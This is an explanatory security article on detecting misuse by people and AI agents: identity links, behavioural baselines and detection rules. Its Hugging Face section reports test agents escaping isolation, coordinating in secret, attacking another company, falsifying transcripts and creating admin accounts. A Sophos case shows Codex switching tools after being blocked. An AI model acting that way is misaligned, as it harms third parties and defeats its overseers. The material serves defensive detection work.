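Of the six parts of a detection engine, identity links benefit most from sharing. Linking a person to an agent requires matching records about people with records about agents, so two teams with separate registers and no common identifier cannot do it. A baseline of an agent's normal behaviour, or a rule against exports to outside folders, can work without any information about people.

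Suppose the purchasing manager decides to take the price list to a competitor. Her profile shows that she opened contracts she does not handle and changed her agent's instructions. The agent's profile shows an unusual export. She may have used the agent because she thought nobody would connect its export with her.

Suppose instead that she is innocent and a supplier has sent her a document with hidden instructions for her agent. In this attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, the agent obeys text it was only supposed to read. Her profile then shows a file from an unfamiliar sender, and the agent's profile shows a search through her files followed by an export. Linking the two profiles can help clear her as well as detect the attack, because an analyst can check whether the export came after an instruction from her or after the document. With only the log line for the delegated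 action, the analyst would see company data leaving under her name.

A company could link agents to people without a complete shared engine. It could keep separate rule sets and give both teams one register of people and agents. A rule for agents could then look up the state of the linked person's account. Microsoft's Entra ID Protection already does something similar when it flags an agent that signed in for a risky user. The company could still decide separately whether to combine the signals into one score.

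### How links go wrong

Shared links also bring new errors, and the most serious for the people involved is a wrong link, which directs suspicion at someone who did nothing. If the register lists the purchasing manager as the agent's sponsor but a colleague gave the instruction, the agent's signals may raise the manager's score instead of the colleague's. Links can also become wrong when a laptop passes to a new employee, a sponsor changes department, or a second program uses a copy of a key that the register assigns to the first. Each link therefore needs dates, and an alert should show the evidence for the link along with the name it led to.

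When a system fails to link the credentials or devices that one person or agent uses, it splits the evidence about them across several entities. Exabeam gives the example of an agent with three credentials, which its software treats as three unrelated entities. Canale found the same problem with people. Without the device table, an employee's account and laptop became two entities, each with half the evidence, and false alarms rose. Missing links are probably more common for agents than for people, because personnel departments keep track of employees, while many companies still have no complete list of their agents.

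The opposite problem is an entity with too many links. If 300 agents use one service account, a system that passes suspicion along links could treat all 300 as suspects when one of them misbehaves. Canale limits this by passing no risk through entities with more than 150 neighbours. This keeps the graph usable, but the system then ignores the connection that would have revealed an attack spreading through a busy account.

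The type of link between agents helps determine which ones to suspect. Graeber explains that agents built from a Microsoft blueprint sign in through the blueprint's credentials, so anyone who has those credentials can act as any of its agents. A stolen blueprint credential is a good reason to suspect them all. But if one agent has only read a malicious document, the shared blueprint is a weak reason to suspect agents that haven't read it.

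### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An intrusion in July 2026 showed how hard it can be to link agents to one another. OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when agents left their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were trying to pass the tests, and no person had told them to attack the company.

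METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of how many agents were involved. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in the tests. They were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Before METR's report, the public understanding was that one or two agents were involved, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

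Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), software that uses a language model to sort security signals flagged the intrusion by correlating several of them. The company then used its own AI agents to reconstruct a timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events. It recognised the actions, spread over many short-lived computing environments, as one campaign, but could not tell whose agents they were or which model they ran on.

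OpenAI had the missing half of the evidence and had seen parts of it for weeks. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the main warnings were these:

- In late May, an internal team observed an agent using a message board and cases of internet access that the company did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a test and found that agents were using a message board, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue.
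- Late on 4 July, an internal service failed, which caused another alert the next day. Responders found an unauthorised account and took the service offline. The leaders responsible for detection did not yet understand how significant the communication between agents was.
- On 19 July, the monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity systems. At that point nothing connected them to Hugging Face.

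Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have led to an earlier response. The failure was only partly one of identity resolution, because in June the responders linked the activity to the right test but judged it harmless.

The two companies linked their investigations through exact matches between identifiers, without needing to compare the agents' behaviour with a baseline. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion into its own systems. Its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same account at the outside service. Without these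 shared identifiers, each company's records would have meant little to the other.

Separate credentials make it possible to tell agents apart, but a graph also has to record which agents are working together. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research jobs used one shared credential for the internal service on which the agents set up their message board. A log that recorded only that credential would have shown all of those jobs as a single account. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July, but agents were in contact again by 8 July.

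A record of which agent started which would not have revealed the group either, because OpenAI launched the agents for separate tests and they began working together afterwards. In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that 9 had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. The evidence for those links was in the content of messages. An ordinary entity graph would have connected the agents only through the internal service, which many other agents used for legitimate work. With a limit like Canale's, the graph would have ignored that connection. Without one, it would have linked the 1,200 to many uninvolved agents. An edge recording that two agents exchanged messages, and when, would have been more useful.

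Even with the messages in front of them, METR's investigators at first took a recurring word for the name of a project phase, and learned on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. An organisation that links agents by their own transcripts should therefore check those transcripts against logs the agents cannot change. OpenAI's responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had set up, none of which would have appeared in a register of approved agents.

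The incident is an extreme case, since OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the tests and few companies run so many agents. It is also stronger evidence about links between agents than about links to people, because no employee was misusing an agent. Better links may not have been the quickest remedy, since OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to monitor its agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR did not check that estimate, and a company that buys its agents from a vendor may not be able to see their reasoning.

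## Baselines for people and baselines for agents

Once the software has attributed the export of the price list to the purchasing manager's agent, it can compare the export with what that agent normally does. Most products check up to three things: whether the activity is new for the entity, whether the amount is unusual, and whether similar entities do the same.

### Three kinds of baseline

A novelty baseline keeps a record of which pairs have occurred before. For an entity e and an item x:

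novelty(e, x) = 1 if e has never appeared with x before, otherwise 0

The manager's new laptop scores 1 the first time she uses it and 0 after that. This baseline is weak in large organisations because people there constantly do new things. Canale ran novelty baselines on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, and they produced 32,000 signals a day because millions of legitimate logins were also a user's first on a particular machine.

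A volume baseline measures how far a count is from its average:

z = (x − μ) / σ

Here x is today's count, μ is the mean of past daily counts and σ is their standard deviation, which measures how much they usually vary. If the manager opens 40 files a day on average with a standard deviation of 15, a day with 70 files has a z-score of 2. A common threshold is 3. If her daily counts follow a bell curve, she will cross it by chance about once in 740 days.

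Comparison with a peer group uses the same formula but takes μ and σ from similar entities, such as everyone in the purchasing department. It works for a new employee with no history, and it can expose someone whose own history already includes the misconduct. But peers also differ for innocent reasons. Yan and colleagues built a detection system that compares a suspicious item with the most similar known item and with harmless items of the same type, and its instructions include a warning that a difference alone does not indicate an attack.

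### Which features carry over to agents

Working hours, which seem to be the biggest difference between people and agents, don't always distinguish them, because many agents work mainly when someone is using them. *TraceDance* (2026) found that users wrote 74.8% of the inputs in recorded Claude Code sessions but only 30.8% in OpenClaw sessions. The rest came from the harness, the software that runs the model, and included scheduled "heartbeats" that wake the agent up. Night-time activity is therefore more suspicious in some agents than in others.

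The time of day also helps in judging whether a volume is normal. In Canale's simulation, baselines that ignored the hour raised alerts on nightly backups and missed 12 of 14 abnormal spikes in data copying.

Location has to be interpreted differently for agents. Two sign-ins from distant countries within an hour suggest that someone has stolen a person's password, but copies of an agent can run in two countries at once for ordinary technical reasons. An agent's hosting environment is a more useful signal. If an agent that always runs in the company's cloud account signs in from a home broadband connection, someone may have copied its key. An agent on the manager's laptop shares her location, so her baseline applies to it.

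Volume means much the same for people and agents, but a few very long sessions can distort the z-score. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used coding agents. The median session had 25 tool calls, but the mean was 101 and one session in a hundred had 1,438 or more. Such long sessions raise both μ and σ, so a session with several times the usual activity may still have a low z-score.

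Long tails are not unique to agents, however. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, found a median of 13 model calls per session for a Microsoft research agent and 160 at the 99th percentile. For Microsoft's workplace chat tool, the figures were 3 and 52, so its tail was longer relative to the median. Percentiles work better than z-scores for both.

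To measure how varied an entity's activity is, the software should count the folders, databases and destinations that the entity uses, because these mean the same for a person and an agent. Tool names are much less informative. Zhu and colleagues observed more than 80 tools, but the three most common in each product accounted for over 80% of the calls. *AgentLogs* (2026) classified 28.5 million tool calls by cloud agents on GitHub, and 37.4% of them were shell commands. An agent can use a shell command to run a harmless test or to copy a database, and the tool name is the same in both cases.

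The order of steps helps detect abnormal behaviour in both people and agents. In Canale's simulation, a model of event order was the best single technique for attacks involving people, although it raised about 14,000 false alarms a day. For agents, *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) describes software that learns the order of tool calls from past runs. Its example is an agent that reads a patient's symptoms and recommends hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological distress needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the software learns that the agent may call those two tools in either order. But it flags a run in which the agent recommends a department before looking up the symptoms. A further check looks for runs that follow a familiar order but make no sense, such as one that sends a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat clinic.

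Liu and colleagues tested the software on a healthcare agent and a procurement agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs for each. It achieved F1 scores of 0.93 and 0.96, where F1 combines recall with the share of flagged runs that were abnormal. They constructed the abnormal runs to break the order or the logic of the task. The result therefore shows that software can learn a workflow, but it is weaker evidence that the software can detect attackers who stay within that workflow.

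Failed attempts have different causes for people and agents. A person may fail to log in because of a mistyped password, while an agent's login usually fails because a key has expired or an administrator has changed its permissions. Agents also run into refusals during normal work and try another route. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes a behavioural profile that includes the share of failed steps from which an agent recovers. A security team may find the recovery itself suspicious, for example when an agent is refused access to a folder and then opens it with another credential.

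### Features that only agents have

An agent's profile can include how often it calls each tool, how many steps it takes and how deeply its calls are nested. It can also include token use, the amount of text the model reads and writes (these tokens are unrelated to sign-in tokens).

Token use is a noisy feature. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on eight models on 500 programming problems, four times each. On average, the heaviest run used about twice as many tokens as the lightest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Agents in heavy runs often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. A spike may therefore mean an agent is stuck. A theft may not cause a spike, since an agent can export a price list with one command without reading it.

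The assigned task is more useful because the software can compare the agent's actions with it, not only with past behaviour. If the manager asks for a supplier report, the agent should query the supplier database and write a document. An export to an outside folder does not fit that task, even on the agent's first day. For *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts about how to detect AI systems outside human control. The experts consistently favoured signs such as an agent doing far more than its task requires. The study rates round-the-clock activity as a poor sign because it is easy to mimic.

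Comparing the agent's actions with its task has two limits. Almost any action could fit a vague task such as "help me prepare for the meeting", and a thief using the manager's session can write a task that matches the export. The comparison works better against prompt injection, where the agent departs from what the manager asked, provided the software takes the task from her request and not from the agent's account of it.

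### What goes wrong in a pooled baseline

Suppose people in a company read 40 files a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and agents read 4,000, with a standard deviation of 600. One day a person reads 400. That person's z-score against the baseline for people is (400 − 40) / 15 = 24, which is extreme.

Now suppose the company puts equal numbers of people and agents into one baseline. The mean is 2,020. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) is the average of the two variances plus the square of half the distance between the means:

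σ² = (15² + 600²) / 2 + 1,980² ≈ 4,100,500, so σ ≈ 2,025

The person's z-score is now (400 − 2,020) / 2,025 = −0.8. The software would treat someone who read ten times the normal number of files as slightly less active than average. The person could read about 8,100 files before reaching a z-score of 3.

| Baseline | Mean | Standard deviation | z: person reads 400 | z: agent reads 4,000 | z: agent reads 7,000 |
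|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 40 | 15 | +24 | n/a | n/a |
| Agents only | 4,000 | 600 | n/a | 0 | +5 |
| Pooled, half agents | 2,020 | 2,025 | −0.8 | +1.0 | +2.5 |
| Pooled, one in 20 an agent | 238 | 874 | +0.2 | +4.3 | +7.7 |

A baseline pooled from equal numbers of people and agents also misses the agent that reads 7,000 files. With one agent for every 19 people, the pooled baseline still misses the person but flags every agent on an ordinary day.

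A pooled baseline remains unreliable even with better statistics. A logarithmic scale often helps with skewed counts, but on that scale 400 falls exactly halfway between the two groups, because it is ten times 40 and a tenth of 4,000. A clustering model would identify 400 files as unusual, because few people or agents read that many. But unless it also uses the type of entity, it would accept a person who reads 4,000, because that count is normal for an agent. A model that does use the type has in effect learned separate baselines for people and agents.

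Delegated access causes the same problem within one account if the log does not show whether the manager or her agent read each file. Their combined daily total of files read would have a mean of 4,040 and a standard deviation of about 600, so a thief who read an extra 360 files would raise the z-score by only 0.6.

### Agents with no history

Some people object that agents cannot have useful baselines. Many agents exist too briefly to build a history, the same agent behaves differently from run to run, and a new model or prompt can suddenly change its behaviour.

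The lack of history is called the cold-start problem, and new employees have it too. Canale's detectors learned for 12 hours before scoring began. Most of Exabeam's baselines need two weeks, and even that is a small sample. If daily counts follow a bell curve, an estimate of σ from n days has a typical relative error of about 1/√(2(n − 1)), or 20% for 14 days. A helper agent that runs for four minutes stops long before it has two weeks of history.

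The usual answer is to profile the role instead of the individual agent. Fifty agents that prepare supplier reports provide 50 daily counts on their first day, enough to reduce the error to about 10%, although all 50 may share whatever was unusual about that day. The software can then give more weight to an agent's own record as it grows:

baseline mean = (n × own mean + k × role mean) / (n + k)

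With k set at 10, an agent with five days of history gets one third of its baseline from its own record and two thirds from its role. The same formula works for a new buyer in the purchasing department.

A role profile misses an agent whose behaviour is unusual for that agent but ordinary for the group, and it depends on someone defining the roles sensibly. Grouping agents by the template used to create them is a convenient starting point, but the purchasing and personnel departments may use the same template for quite different work.

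A company can also create a history for an agent in advance, which it cannot do for a person. It can run the agent a hundred times on typical tasks before giving it access to real data. The baseline will only be as good as the test tasks, but it will be available on the agent's first day.

### Are agents more or less predictable than people?

Security writers disagree, mostly without measurements, about whether agents are more predictable than people. Huang, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fortifying the Agentic Web* that agents are more predictable than users in some respects because they follow programmed objectives and constraints. Willbanks (2026), who works for Exabeam, calls agent activity "highly variable" in *Why AI Agents Behave Like Insiders in the Agentic Enterprise*.

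Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, provides the most direct measurement. He ran six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and scheduling a meeting with its sender. Each model did each task ten times, for 1,140 runs in all. He then compared every pair of runs of the same task by the same model. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity was 0.87 for the sequence of tools the agent used and 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details it passes to each tool. Clear tasks scored 0.89 for tools and 0.72 for arguments, while deliberately vague ones scored 0.79 and 0.52.

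Yagubyan describes the variation in arguments as benign because it did not predict whether the agent completed the task. But some arguments matter a great deal for security. Exports to a company folder and to an outside folder can use the same tool at the same point in the sequence and differ only in destination. A baseline of tool order would miss that difference, while tracking every argument would also flag differences in wording. It is more practical to track a few arguments, such as destinations, recipients and data sensitivity.

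These tests used simulated tools that always gave the same answers, and models that have since been replaced. Real work adds variation. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) reports "wildly different footprints" in token use when an agent repeated the same prompt on the same code.

Agents do have habits, though. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) trained a classifier to identify the model behind an agent from its actions in a web browser, with F1 scores above 0.7 for most models. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) found that such behavioural fingerprints worked almost as well on coding tasks that were not in the training data, so they reflect the agent's style and not just the task. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) changed which tools were reliable without telling the agents, and found that they adopted a few recurring routines.

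Anomaly detection depends on noticing unfamiliar agents, which is harder than recognising known ones. In *Known By Their Actions*, the classifier was much weaker at spotting models outside its training data. For most agents it scored above about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

None of these studies compared agents with people doing the same work, so they don't show which are more predictable. They do show that the blanket objection to baselining agents is wrong. An agent with a narrow, clearly specified job is fairly stable in the order of its steps and its choice of tools, so both are reasonable to baseline. Its token use and total activity are much less stable, and an agent that accepts any request is harder to profile on every measure. For the purchasing manager's agent, an export to a new destination is therefore a better signal than an afternoon of unusually high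 activity.

### When the model or prompt changes

A model update can change one feature of an agent's behaviour and leave another almost the same. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) compared how models use tools over a series of tasks. The four models it shows in detail made between 13.07 and 13.81 calls per task to the systems they were working on. But GPT-5.4 looked up its past records 0.14 times per task, while GPT-5.5 did so 6.41 times. A company that switched from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could keep its baseline for calls to those systems but would get many false alarms about record lookups.

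Switching an agent to another company's model can change even its basic behaviour. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) ran several models in the same harness. GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits with Python scripts, compared with under 5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when an agent's model changes, the company should suspend the agent, discard its baseline and build a new one from validation runs before the agent resumes work. This strict approach is reasonable for an agent that can make payments, but few companies would stop every report-writing agent for each update. They could instead keep a baseline for each model version and test the new version before switching.

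*RADE* (2026) gives a simple measure for such a test:

D = requests whose outcome changed / requests tested

An outcome is a type of response, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If 14 of 200 test requests have a different outcome under the new version, D is 7%. D doesn't count changes within an outcome, such as a different export destination, so testers should compare important arguments too. They should also run the old version twice to see how much its outcomes vary between runs, because a D of 7% could be mostly noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions, repeat runs of the same version disagreed in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases.

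A company cannot always rely on version numbers to decide when to test. The same paper cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. A company that rents its model should therefore repeat the test regularly, even when the provider has announced no change.

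### Slow drift and intruders who train the baseline

Normal behaviour also changes gradually. The manager takes on new suppliers, and her agent may become more efficient. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that stores what it learns from earlier runs. Its running time and token use fell substantially over five repetitions of a task. A baseline has to follow such changes, or false alarms will accumulate.

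An intruder can exploit this. Suppose a thief controls the manager's account, and the software flags any day more than 3 standard deviations above her mean of 40 files. The threshold starts at 40 + 3 × 15 = 85 files. Suppose older days lose weight with a half-life of 30 days, as in the system that Anderson and colleagues described, so each new day contributes about 2.3% of the baseline. If the thief keeps each day's total at the threshold, the mean rises a little every day, and the standard deviation rises too because the extreme days make her behaviour look more variable. After 23 days, the thief can read 400 files in a day without raising a signal.

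Most of that speed comes from the growing standard deviation. If the software held it at 15 and updated only the mean, the thief would need about ten months. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, derived mathematical limits on how effective this kind of attack can be against a detector that measures distance from a moving average, including when the attacker supplies only a limited share of the data. These results are more reassuring for a role profile built from 50 agents than for a single account, where the thief may supply most of the activity.

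The simplest defence is to keep an old copy of the baseline and compare the current one with it every month. Another is to compare the manager with their peers, since 400 files would still be 24 standard deviations above the norm for people at the company. Both defences work for agents too, and a company can rerun an agent on its original test tasks to see whether it still behaves as it did.

Some attacks on agents involve no drift. Huang and colleagues describe malicious instructions that stay dormant in an agent's memory until an event triggers them. The agent's behaviour would match its baseline until then, and the first signal might be the export itself.

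### Which parts people and agents can share

Baselines for people and agents can share almost all of their methods. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the security vendor Splunk, Sharad argues that only the entity producing the data is new. Canale's simulation uses the same methods for people and services. The blending formula for newcomers and the checks against slow drift also work for people and agents.

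People and agents should have separate histories, peer groups and thresholds. Sharad warns that judging agents by human standards risks many false alarms, while treating them as ordinary automation risks missing anomalies. Settings for hours, location and failed attempts need to depend on how the agent runs. Agent profiles also need measures of the assigned task and token use, which people's profiles do not have.

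If the results are to go into a shared risk score, they also need a common scale. A z-score of 3 may occur once in two years for a steady employee and every week for an erratic agent. One solution is to convert each result into its rarity within the entity's own baseline:

p = (1 + past days with a count at least as high) / (1 + all past days)

If the manager has 250 days of history and none was as busy as today, p is 1/251, or 0.4%. For a new agent with 14 days of history, p cannot fall below 1/15, or about 7%, however strangely the agent behaves. The formula thus prevents the software from reporting more certainty than the history supports. If the software adds 14 days of records from each of 50 agents in the same role, p can fall to about 0.14%.

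## Fixed rules and the scenarios a list of them misses

Detection rules work even for an agent with no history, because someone has already decided which events matter. Security teams have collected thousands of such rules for people and computers, and vendors now write others for AI agents.

### How a rule is written

Many rules are written in Sigma, an open format that software translates into a particular SIEM's query language. The Sigma project's main collection contains more than 3,000 rules. A basic Sigma rule applies to one log record at a time and lists the values that certain fields must have.

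The rule below is simplified from one reproduced in *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026), a study of how Sigma rules change. It is meant to detect attempts to disable the scheduled tasks behind Windows' protection and recovery features.

```
RULE    Important Windows task removed
WHEN    someone deletes or disables a scheduled task
AND     the task belongs to Windows Defender, BitLocker,
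        System Restore or one of four others
UNLESS  the account name ends in "$"
THEN    raise an alert
```

A maintainer added the "unless" line in December 2022 because Windows Defender removes and re-creates its own tasks during upgrades, which triggered an alert each time. Names that end in a dollar sign belong to machine accounts, so the rule now applies mainly to people. It would also exempt an AI agent that runs as a background service under a machine account, a case the maintainer probably didn't consider.

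The second rule, for agents, simplifies the September 2026 version of *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025) by Elastic, which sells a SIEM and endpoint security software.

```
RULE    AI tool touches a sensitive file
WHEN    a program opens, creates or changes a file
AND     the program is claude, cursor, codex, copilot
        or another AI tool on the list
AND     the file stores passwords, cookies or cloud keys,
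        or runs whenever a command line starts
UNLESS  the file is "Local State" in one of Windows'
        folders for application data
THEN    raise an alert (severity high, risk score 73)
```

Anyone can audit a rule like this by reading it. The description of Elastic's rule mentions SSH keys, which log a user in to a server, but the rule's condition has no pattern for their usual file names. Elastic notes that on Linux the rule covers only newly created files, because its software does not yet record when a program opens a file on that system. An agent that reads a stored password on a Linux server would therefore not trigger the rule.

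### Exceptions and retirement

When a rule causes too many false alarms, maintainers usually add an exception. In an early version of its rule, Elastic exempted only the Claude desktop program when it opened its own Local State file. By version 4, the exception also covered a second folder where Windows may keep that file. The September version exempts every AI tool on the list when it opens any application's Local State file in those folders. Each change probably removed false alarms, but an agent can now open another application's Local State file there without triggering the rule.

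Exceptions are rarely removed. Over nine years of Sigma's history, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran counted 1,642 occasions when maintainers added exceptions and 304 when they removed them. They estimate that 86.7% of exceptions are still in force after three years, and exceptions last just as long on rules that are the collection's only coverage of an attack technique. Their explanation is that someone is responsible for adding an exception as soon as noise appears, but nobody is responsible for removing it, which requires knowing why it was added. Many exceptions are also easy to exploit. An attacker without special permissions could qualify for 64.1% of the exceptions based on a file path just by choosing a file name. Sigma's maintainers respond to reports from many organisations, so a single company may handle exceptions differently.

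Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, studied the histories of 6,859 rules from Sigma and the software company Splunk. Maintainers had changed the logic of about 56% of them. Between a quarter and a third kept switching between catching more and raising fewer false alarms. Maintainers deleted rules less often, removing 283 of 4,204 Sigma rules and 345 of 2,655 Splunk rules by April 2026. Splunk labels a rule "deprecated" when it no longer maintains it, usually with the reason and any replacement, according to its *Status of detection analytics*.

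Rules for agents may go out of date faster because they often depend on product names. Version 4 of Elastic's rule had a condition for an agent called OpenClaw. The September version drops that condition and lists newer names such as Windsurf and Goose. An agent missing from the list can open any of the sensitive files without triggering the rule.

### When one rule is enough

Some events justify a response on their own. *BlueSTAR* (2026) describes an automated defence system with nine detectors that each respond to a single event. One of them ends a session when an ordinary program reads the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that holds login credentials. Waiting for a second signal would give an intruder time to use those credentials. One of Canale's designs also sends severe rule matches straight to analysts and combines only behavioural signals into a score.

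Few events are unambiguous everywhere, though. A Sigma rule for the same kind of LSASS access has seven groups of exceptions for programs such as Task Manager and the antivirus product Malwarebytes.

Rules also suit many agents because a company can list every tool, data source and destination an agent needs, then check each action against that list. The supplier-report agent, for example, might need to read the supplier database and write to the reports folder. A rule can then flag an export to an outside folder on the agent's first day, with no threshold to tune. Nobody could write such a list for a person such as the purchasing manager, whose job includes dealing with whatever comes up.

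Datadog's *Triage and Investigate AI Guard Signals* describes a product that supports this approach. A customer sets a policy for an agent's tools, the product labels tool calls as allowed or blocked, and detection rules can use those labels. A company with a complete list could block the export, and the rule would then report the attempt.

This check is only as exact as the list. An agent that can run shell commands can do almost anything, so the list has to restrict commands and destinations as well as tool names. An agent that accepts any request from any employee will need such a long list that the check loses most of its value.

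### Signals that only agents produce

Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, describe how they ran three coding agents and recorded what each did at the level of the operating system. In one session, an agent went through five rounds of consulting its model and running a command within 10 seconds. The operating system logged 64 program launches, while the developer saw a single reply. The researchers, who work for the security company Sysdig, wrote rules for four events:

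- Someone installs an agent on a machine.
- A program other than the agent accesses the folder with the agent's settings and login tokens.
- The agent reads a sensitive file.
- Someone starts the agent with its safety controls switched off.

A person can read a sensitive file too, but the other three events have no close human equivalent. A related Elastic rule, *Unusual Process Modifying GenAI Configuration File*, covers changes to the files that determine which plugins and outside tools an agent loads. An intruder who edits such a file can influence everything the agent does later.

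Prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions planted in what it reads, is harder to detect because the operating system records nothing when it happens. Hernández and Lo Prete therefore look for its consequences, such as an agent opening a file of credentials.

Datadog's product checks the text of an agent's prompts and tool calls for signs of an attack, such as planted instructions, and customers can write rules about the results. The documentation gives the example of an alert after more than five denied actions in ten minutes. This alert can catch an attacker who keeps trying, but it would miss a single planted instruction that works. The rule also depends on the product's assessment of each prompt, which can be wrong, so it is less exact than a check against a list of tools.

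### Applying rules for people to agents, and the reverse

Coding agents already trigger rules that security companies wrote for human intruders. The analysis in Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) covers a week of the company's own data from Windows computers in June. Counted by machine, 56.2% of the blocking-rule matches caused by agents concerned access to credentials, and 28.8% concerned the execution of suspicious code. Three of the cases were:

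- **Claude Code** used an add-on for controlling a web browser, which decrypted sensitive data stored by the browser. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but says that the rule was right to fire.
- **OpenAI's Codex** tried to download Python's official installer with certutil, a Windows tool for managing certificates that intruders often misuse for downloads. Sophos blocked several attempts. The agent then switched to another built-in Windows tool, which Sophos also blocked.
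- **Cursor** ran a script that tried to place a file in the Windows startup folder, where it would run at every login. Sophos blocked it and could not confirm what it was for.

The Codex case is a problem for defenders because they have long treated switching tools after one is blocked as a sign of a human attacker. Sophos says agents now do this routinely, though it describes the change as not yet large. The company did not publish the number of machines or say how many agents triggered nothing, so its data can't be used to calculate a false-alarm rate.

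Security companies differ on what to do about such alerts. Sophos has already adjusted one old rule for disguised PowerShell commands, but argues that other rules should keep firing because the activity is risky whoever does it. Elastic (2026) treats an agent's involvement as a reason for more suspicion. One of its rules rates any alert from its endpoint software as critical if the program or its direct parent is an AI coding tool, because the cause could be a planted instruction.

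Elastic's rule may be noisy on a developer's laptop, but a blanket exception for agents would be worse. An exception for everything that Claude Code starts would also apply when the agent followed a planted instruction. If the exception relied on the program's name, an intruder could exploit it by renaming a file. A narrow exception, for one agent running one command to one destination, would lose much less detection coverage.

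A rule for agents also needs some way to recognise them. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) compared an agent with an ordinary script that used the same shell and connection pattern but contacted a different remote service. Rules based only on behaviour had to flag both or neither, while the study's own detector could identify the agent by the address of the language model service it contacted.

Rules for agents fail in other ways when a company applies them to people. Without its list of AI programs, Elastic's rule for sensitive files would fire whenever a browser opened its own cookies. Rules about prompts or an agent's safety settings would never fire, because people's work produces no records of either. Even a rule that looks the same for people and agents may need different settings. Canale's rule for five refused access requests in ten minutes resembles Datadog's example, but an agent that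 retries automatically could reach that limit in seconds with no malicious intent behind it.

Rules about harmful outcomes are easier to share between people and agents. Hernández and Lo Prete report that many existing detections apply to agents unchanged, including those for reverse shells, connections that give an outsider control of a machine. A company can reasonably share rules for outcomes like these and keep separate ones for pace, retries and the tools that people and agents normally use.

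### Why a list runs out

A company can write a rule for each of its signals, but not for every combination of them. With 40 signals, there are 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 pairs and 40 × 39 × 38 / 6 = 9,880 sets of three. A 41st signal would add 40 pairs and 780 sets of three.

Suppose 25 of the 40 signals are about people and 15 are about agents:

| Size of combination | Total | Only people | Only agents | Both |
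|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two signals | 780 | 300 | 105 | 375 |
| Three signals | 9,880 | 2,300 | 455 | 7,125 |

If one team writes rules only about people and another writes rules only about agents, no one covers the mixed combinations in the last column, which make up nearly half of the pairs (375) and 72% of the sets of three. The purchasing manager's new laptop and her agent's export are one of those pairs.

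Engineers write rules for some combinations. Elastic's *GenAI Process Performing Encoding/Chunking Prior to Network Activity* detects an AI tool that encodes or compresses data and then connects to the network. Graylog's *Sigma Specification 2.0* explains that Sigma now supports rules that fire when several others match within a set time for the same user. But someone still has to choose which rules to combine, and a rule that groups events by user needs an identity link to connect the manager's laptop with her agent's export.

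Most of these combinations are meaningless or too rare to matter, so the problem is somewhat smaller than it looks. An engineer could also cover all 9,880 sets with one rule for any three signals about the same user within an hour. But that rule would give a new laptop the same weight as stolen credentials. Once the engineer gives stronger signals more weight, the rule has become a simple risk score. The number of combinations is therefore a reason not to list them all in advance, but a company still needs rules to supply the signals for the score.

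Elastic investigated an incident from July 2026 on a developer's Mac, where Claude Code was running with permission prompts switched off. Programs started by the agent logged in to a web address, collected figures on spending, and opened a tunnel that made a service on the Mac reachable from the internet. They then installed background jobs to keep the tunnel running. Several rules fired on parts of this activity, but Elastic concluded that no single production rule "owns the full sequence."

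Elastic's analysts reconstructed the sequence from two separate searches that led to the same machine, but they could not tell whether the developer was using an agent to manage a private dashboard or something more serious was happening. A rule for the full sequence would have detected it sooner but would not have shown which explanation was right. Evidence about the developer, such as an unfamiliar sign-in shortly before, might have helped.

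### Two kinds of miss

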